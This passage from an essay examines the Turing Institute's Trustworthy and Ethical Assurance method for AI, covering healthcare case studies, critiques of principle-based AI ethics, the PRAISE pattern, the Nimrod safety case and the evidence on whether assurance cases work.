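In the first example, Burr and colleagues applied the lifecycle to a University of York tool that predicts whether patients with type 2 diabetes are at risk of hypertension (high blood pressure). The developers trained and tested the tool on 42,000 patient records from the Bradford area, using the 20 most frequently recorded variables and combining the predictions of four machine learning models. Burr and colleagues wrote fairness questions for 12 stages of the lifecycle, such as whether the project had a diverse team, who cleaned the data and who can start an update.

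The questions drew attention to decisions that the developers would need to defend. They had filled in missing values in patients' records with the average from other patients. They had chosen their models because researchers often use them for diabetes, and their performance measures because these were the software's defaults. Burr and colleagues do not consider popular models or default measures inherently unfair, but they want the assurance case to justify choosing them.

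If people with poor access to care have more gaps in their records, filling the gaps with averages will make these patients look more typical than they are. The two default measures were accuracy and Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for agreement by chance. Either measure, calculated across all patients, could hide poor results for one group, as the 98% figure did for the invented diagnostic tool.

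Going through the lifecycle also raised questions of fairness to clinicians, who might be blamed when the tool is wrong or have to monitor it without being given the time. Looking at fairness this broadly is useful, but it can make fairness cover everything a good project does. At a workshop that used the same diabetes example, several researchers struggled to write claims that were specifically about fairness rather than just good project management.

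The second study, of CemrgApp, a platform for analysing images of the heart, began with a working definition of fairness. Assuring the whole platform would have been too much for a first attempt, so the team chose one tool, which measures scar tissue in the heart's upper left chamber. The team used four attributes of fairness as strategies: bias mitigation, diversity and inclusivity, equitable impact, and non-discrimination. Under these it wrote six property claims, with three pieces of evidence in the draft diagram.

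The support for the six claims was uneven:

- **Less variation between operators, to limit cognitive bias:** a reproducibility study supported this.
- **Visualisations that help patients take part in decisions:** the team had no evidence yet and suggested surveys and focus groups.
- **An intuitive interface:** the team had written an operating procedure with clinicians but still wanted formal usability tests.
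- **Open-source and easily accessible software:** the public code and licence proved the first part, though they are weaker evidence of easy access.
- **Low demand for computing resources:** the team was still looking for a suitable measure.
- **No discrimination between patient groups:** women made up 42% of the input data, but the team lacked the diverse datasets it needed to check accuracy across other groups.

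The last of these is closest to what most people would mean by a fair medical tool, and it had some of the weakest support. A balanced dataset does not show that the tool is equally accurate for everyone. The reproducibility study needs a warrant too, because two operators who get the same result could both be wrong. Burr and colleagues acknowledge that a standardised tool is valuable only if it leads to more accurate diagnosis than manual processing, but the draft diagram includes no claim that it does. The stated context, use by trained professionals to support diagnosis, was also hypothetical, since CemrgApp was purely a research tool.

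The team was new to assurance cases, and Burr and colleagues report that the structure helped it reflect and deliberate. They leave open whether the two routes can be fully integrated. Using both seems worthwhile, because the attributes keep the claims tied to fairness, while the lifecycle helps a team find technical choices, such as filling gaps with averages, that it might not otherwise connect with fairness.

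### Goals other than SAFE-D

The Alan Turing Institute's earlier introduction describes TEA as "neutral with respect to any particular goal", and Burr and colleagues say that teams can use their own principles, such as an organisation's goals. The Institute sorts the 92 techniques in the companion catalogue, TEA Techniques, under explainability, fairness, privacy, reliability, safety and transparency. Only the first two are SAFE-D principles.

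The work on digital twins is the clearest example of this neutrality. The Centre for Digital Built Britain published the Gemini Principles in December 2018 to guide the development of a national digital twin and the sharing of information about the built environment. The nine principles are public good, value creation, insight, security, openness, quality, federation, curation and evolution. In the 2024 project that the Digital Twin Hub describes, researchers used these principles as goals for assurance cases and built the case for quality in the platform. The project report also includes case studies from the British Antarctic Survey and the heart research programme CVD-Net.

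Practitioners seem to need this kind of help. According to the Digital Twin Hub's *Navigating trust and ethics in the digital twin landscape*, most survey respondents rated all nine principles highly relevant, but practitioners reported significant difficulty applying them in their daily work.

Some of the nine are not ethical principles in the usual sense. Federation, for example, means that digital twins should be able to connect and work with one another. A team could still break it down in the same way as fairness, by naming the twins and the setting, defining what counts as a working connection, claiming that the twins can exchange data in a common format, and attaching test results. The SAFE-D attributes would be little help, so the team would have to work out its own attributes.

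## Objections to principles as a basis for assurance, and the replies

A TEA argument can start from almost any goal, so its value depends largely on whether the goal is sensible. Some critics of AI ethics think broad principles make poor starting points because people can endorse them without agreeing on what to do.

### Vagueness and hidden disagreement

Mittelstadt made this criticism in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), when at least 84 initiatives had published principles or values for AI. Many of these lists resembled the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Principlism in medicine involves making these principles more precise and weighing them case by case.

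Mittelstadt doubted that a principles-based approach would transfer well from medicine to AI. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have legal duties to the patient. They also have centuries of professional norms, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and regulators who can end their careers. AI developers come from many disciplines, mostly don't need a licence, and may never learn how their decisions affected anyone. In the private sector, their main duties are to shareholders.

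Without those supports, people may agree on a principle's name but on little else. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found that existing AI ethics guidelines were converging on five principles, including transparency, privacy, and justice and fairness. But the guidelines differed substantially on what the principles meant, why they mattered and how to implement them.

Suppose the council with the housing program has 40 homes and 100 applicants, 50 from each of two neighbourhoods. The records show 30 applicants in urgent need in the first neighbourhood and 10 in the second. Ranking by recorded need would give the first neighbourhood 30 homes and the second 10. Equal shares would give each 20, so ten urgent applicants from the first would wait while ten apparently less urgent ones from the second got homes. A councillor might still prefer equal shares if she thought much of the need in the second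 neighbourhood went unrecorded. Supporters of either rule could sign a statement that the program must be fair.

Burr and Leslie reply that this kind of criticism misunderstands what principles are for. A principle is a starting point for deliberation, and people must specify it for a context before they can act on it. It supplies "pro tanto" reasons, which count in favour of an action but can be outweighed. For example, a clinician may have to restrict the freedom of a patient with a severe mental illness, but can still respect the patient's autonomy in how she provides care.

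Burr and Leslie take this view mainly from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook set out principlism. They combine it with John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. The result is justified but open to revision. The deliberation must also meet certain standards, such as a rational procedure and fair representation.

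This answers the charge of vagueness better than the charge of hidden disagreement, since TEA requires a team to define terms such as "fairness". Mittelstadt already accepts that people have to specify principles. He argues that consensus on a principle does not justify the more specific rules people derive from it, so each step needs its own justification. Even if everyone agrees that the housing program should be fair, that agreement does not justify defining fairness as ranking by recorded need.

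In an assurance case, the disagreement becomes one about which property claims to make. One team could claim that its program ranks applicants accurately by recorded need, and another that its program gives the neighbourhoods equal shares. Both teams could prove their claims, and the council could not use the method to choose between the programs. Reflective equilibrium may not help, because groups that start from different judgements can each arrive at a coherent view. Mittelstadt, citing Clouser and Gert's *A Critique of Principlism* (1990) among other works, expects that principlism cannot resolve some dilemmas. Burr and colleagues nearly concede the point. They recommend the Fairness Compass, a tool that shows the assumptions behind different statistical measures of fairness, but say that people still have to make the hard choices and justify them.

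Moving the disagreement is still useful, because a councillor who objects to ranking by recorded need can point to a particular claim and ask for the reasons behind it, which she could not do with a bare promise of fairness. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) uses principles similarly in its proposal for internal audits. It acknowledges the criticism that AI principles are vague, but treats them as a "North Star" and has auditors investigate whether a system meets its makers' declared principles before it is released. *From What to How* (2019) calls the consensus on principles fragile, partly because each list uses slightly different terms, but also suggests that designing AI with other people would be harder without a common framework.

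Mittelstadt himself wants case studies of real systems to build up precedents. Burr and Leslie similarly hope that argument patterns will emerge from many finished cases, which they think would give the patterns more authority than imposing them from above. That would take far more cases than the healthcare studies contain, and those cases are only partial.

Specifying the principles does not address the other differences between AI development and medicine, such as the lack of professional duties and sanctions. For these, Mittelstadt proposes institutional remedies, including licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with systems built for the public sector. He allows that a commitment to public service may already be implicit in public-sector work, so this part of his objection applies less strongly to the Ministry of Justice than to a private supplier.

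### What the list leaves out

A team could specify all five SAFE-D principles well and still miss something important. One way to look for gaps is to compare SAFE-D with PRAISE, an argument pattern from *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022). PRAISE adapts the four principles of medical ethics and adds transparency in a supporting role. Three of the paper's authors also contributed to the TEA health report, so the paper does not come from hostile critics of SAFE-D.

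| Principle in PRAISE | What it requires | Nearest match in SAFE-D |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | An equitable balance of benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy across the people affected | Fairness |
| Beneficence | Benefit to the people affected | None |
| Non-maleficence | No unjustified harm | Safety and security; data protection |
| Respect for human autonomy | Respect for people's capacity to live by their own reasons | Partly explainability and consent to data use |
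| Transparency (supporting) | Openness about the system and about the assurance process | Explainability and accountability |

The biggest gap in the SAFE-D principles is beneficence, because none of their core attributes requires the team to show that the program is worth having. The council's program could be secure, fair, explainable and well documented without getting anyone housed sooner than the old paper system did.

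The Turing would presumably answer that this question belongs to the SUM Values and to project planning, when Burr and Leslie want teams to ask whether an AI model is the right approach given the resources, data and technologies already available. Dividing the work this way is reasonable inside a project, but someone who reads only the finished argument for fairness will not see how the team decided to go ahead, or whether it seriously considered stopping.

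The omission is a fault in SAFE-D, not in TEA. A team can use TEA to argue that the program houses urgent applicants sooner than the existing method does, and attach trial results. SAFE-D alone cannot show that anyone should build a system, though it can reveal good reasons not to.

PRAISE also differs in its top-level claim, which is that using a system in a particular context is ethically acceptable overall. Porter and colleagues define this as meaning that no affected stakeholder could reasonably object. Their worked example is a hypothetical robo-taxi service in a city centre. Suppose passengers get cheap journeys while cyclists bear most of the collision risk. A team could argue under safety that the total risk is low enough, and under fairness that the taxis serve every district equally. PRAISE's principle of justice requires the team to compare the passengers' gain with the cyclists'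 risk. Five separate SAFE-D cases could all succeed without anyone making that comparison.

But PRAISE also relies heavily on a contested word, "reasonably". A taxi driver who loses her job to the service has an objection, but people will disagree about whether it is reasonable. Porter and colleagues want affected people to help build and check each case, which should bring out such objections but may not settle them. They also accept that their standard is higher than much proposed regulation requires. A small team might do better to argue well for one SAFE-D principle and add a claim about benefit than to make a poor complete argument for acceptability.

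### Ethics washing and the Nimrod review

A company can sign up to a set of principles with almost no effort, and doing so may improve its reputation. Mittelstadt warns that such promises also give policymakers a reason not to regulate. An assurance case takes more work, but a diagram full of claims and documents can make a poor argument look rigorous.

This happened with the safety case that BAE Systems drew up for Nimrod XV230, an RAF aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Burr and Leslie report that Charles Haddon-Cave's independent review of 2009 called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case contained many errors and "missed the key dangers". Haddon-Cave found that the work had become essentially a paperwork and "tick-box" exercise, and he raised questions about the ethical culture at BAE Systems.

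Burr and Leslie respond that the failure came partly from the organisation, and that an assurance case is only one part of a wider commitment to reflection and responsible development. They are probably right, but the defence is awkward because, if assurance cases work only in organisations with a healthy culture, they are least reliable where outsiders most need them. Burr and Leslie also argue that ethical assurance guards against superficial ethics washing because teams must document how their actions support their claims, but the Nimrod safety case was also supposed to provide that kind of documentation.

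Research on codes of ethics gives some support to the emphasis on culture. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations had embedded them in their culture and actively enforced them.

Even an honest team may produce a biased case, because it starts from the conclusion that its system is fair and then looks for supporting evidence. The Assurance Case Working Group, which maintains the standard for Goal Structuring Notation, acknowledges that assurance cases rarely include arguments both for and against a claim, as a court case would. It suggests that teams look for hazards, invite disagreement and discuss counter-evidence, and it has added a form of dialogue to its notation. None of TEA's four core elements is for evidence against a claim. If the housing team left out a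 test that its program had failed, the diagram would not show the omission.

Burr and colleagues reply by appealing to public reason, the idea that people who make decisions affecting others should justify them with reasons those others could accept. If a team cannot offer such reasons, its choices may be indefensible. They want teams to open their assurance cases to criticism in what they call the "court of public reason". Critics can then find the weak steps in the argument, and the team can improve the case or others can use the law to hold the team to account.

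Burr and colleagues point to a safety engineering rule as a model: risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Engineers may disagree about a particular risk but still accept the rule. The comparison helps up to a point. An engineer using ALARP can tell roughly when she has done enough, because further reductions would take unreasonable effort. It is harder to tell when a housing program is fair enough, particularly when people disagree about whether equal shares would make it fairer or less fair. Burr and Leslie themselves thought it unclear whether this approach to risk would carry over to ethical assurance.

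Public criticism also requires a published case, and Burr and colleagues accept that privacy, intellectual property and the danger of helping malicious users can all limit what a team publishes. Burr and Leslie suggest tiered versions of a case, with independent auditors for sensitive evidence. The auditors seem essential, because they can ask for a failed test that the team left out and that a member of the public may not know exists.

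People also need the time and knowledge to criticise a case. Burr and Leslie draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that trust depends on being able to check one another's claims and admits that many people find this hard. In 2021, Burr and Leslie worried that automation could produce "floods of documentation" and leave the public to make sense of it. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance*, a planning note that the TEA team wrote after a meeting in April 2024, raises the possibility of adding language models to the platform to help users. Such help could make both good and bad cases easier to write.

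The appeal to public reason therefore works best when the case is published and the team has to answer informed critics. It offers little protection when a supplier shows its case only to customers. Those customers need an independent reviewer who can look for counter-evidence and reject the case.

### Cost and evidence of benefit

Burr and Leslie respond to the complaint that their method is too demanding by saying that "No one said ethics was easy". They add that the effort should be proportionate to the risk. A team on a low-risk project might use the method only to guide its thinking and keep a short record, and other teams can reuse documents they already have to produce. Burr and Leslie also expect argument patterns and certification schemes to reduce the work over time. However, the 2024 planning note still describes the platform as requiring a high level of expertise from its users.

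It is unclear whether assurance cases work, which makes the burden of producing them harder to accept. Burr and Leslie call the evidence inconclusive even for safety cases, and cite two reasons from earlier work by Mark Sujan and Ibrahim Habli, who study safety in healthcare. Safety cases mostly guard against rare disasters, so there are few events to count. Industries also produce them in such different ways that it is hard to know which part of the process helped.

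The best evidence here comes from healthcare. Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, studied the first documented attempt to use safety cases for clinical pathways, such as prescribing for newly admitted patients. Eight NHS hospital sites took part from 2011 to 2014, and five continued until 2016 along with one new site. Each team had to identify the hazards in its pathway, try to control them and write a safety case, mainly for the hospital's senior leaders. The researchers conducted 143 interviews with clinical staff, programme leaders and senior managers, spent more than 850 hours observing, and analysed the 13 safety cases that the teams submitted. A fourteenth was never submitted because one site struggled to carry out the programme.

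Staff broadly welcomed the approach. Mapping a whole pathway helped them find hidden hazards, and they liked having one document that described how safe the system was. Some senior leaders saw less value in it because their existing risk registers seemed to do much the same job. The work also took scarce skills and time. The typical submission was 43 pages with its appendices, and the longest was 360.

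The teams often could not fix the hazards they found. Some were beyond the control of front-line staff, and a few seemed to be beyond the control of even the hospital's board. Leaders also had to decide whether to deal with these newly identified risks before other problems that had already harmed patients. Teams therefore struggled to show that they had reduced risks as far as reasonably practicable. Some used their safety cases to ask for attention and resources instead.

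An AI team could easily end up in the same position. It may discover that its data leave out poorer patients but have no power over the hospitals that collect the data. An honest assurance case would then be most useful as an argument for changing something or for not deploying the system, but a team under pressure to launch may be tempted to write a more favourable case.

Liberati and colleagues based these findings mainly on interviews and documents, which can show what staff thought of safety cases but not whether the cases made patients safer. No regulator reviewed the cases, and one with the power to refuse approval might have made hospitals take the unresolved hazards more seriously.

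Sujan and Habli (2023) were more optimistic in *Changing the patient safety mindset*, arguing that safety cases would be a valuable addition to patient safety practice. Makers of health IT for the NHS in England have had to submit safety cases since 2013, though with a narrow focus on technology and limited support from organisations. Sujan and Habli are well informed but have a stake in the debate. According to the paper's published record, both belonged to the team behind the programme that Liberati and colleagues evaluated. Habli also co-wrote the TEA health report, and Sujan reviewed a draft of it.

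For TEA itself, Burr and colleagues held three workshops in 2023, one with regulators and policymakers, one with practitioners such as developers and product managers, and one with researchers. The first two groups discussed set questions, and the practitioners also built part of an assurance case for a hypothetical healthcare system. The researchers wrote claims and suggested evidence for the diabetes tool. Three members of the project team coded the results independently before agreeing on themes. Burr and colleagues do not say how many people took part, and they designed the workshops to improve the platform rather than to test it.

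The regulators liked the idea of requiring developers to explain in advance how they had made a system fair, but noted that a developer cannot easily guarantee that other people will use the system fairly after its release. The practitioners said that ethical reflection usually starts only when someone identifies a specific risk, or when harm has occurred and people worry about the company's reputation. Security and data privacy get more resources because the law requires them. This supports Mittelstadt's view that principles need outside enforcement, and it suggests that few companies would adopt TEA just because the method is good.

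The workshops helped identify what people wanted and what might stop them from using TEA, but they could not show whether TEA makes systems fairer. In the 2024 planning note, an empirical study of teams using the platform was still only a possible project. The note lists sensible questions for such a study, including whether TEA helps teams identify ethical hazards and whether people are willing to disclose the gaps they find. It also suggests comparing TEA with other kinds of help, such as an expert facilitator or a language model.

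Such a study should be easier to run than a test of whether safety cases prevent air crashes. Burr and Leslie expect ethical assurance to be as hard to evaluate as safety assurance, but unfair decisions can be more common than crashes, and a housing or triage program may make thousands of decisions a year. Researchers could give several teams the same housing dataset with known faults, ask some to build an assurance case and others to work with a facilitator, and count the faults each team finds and reports.
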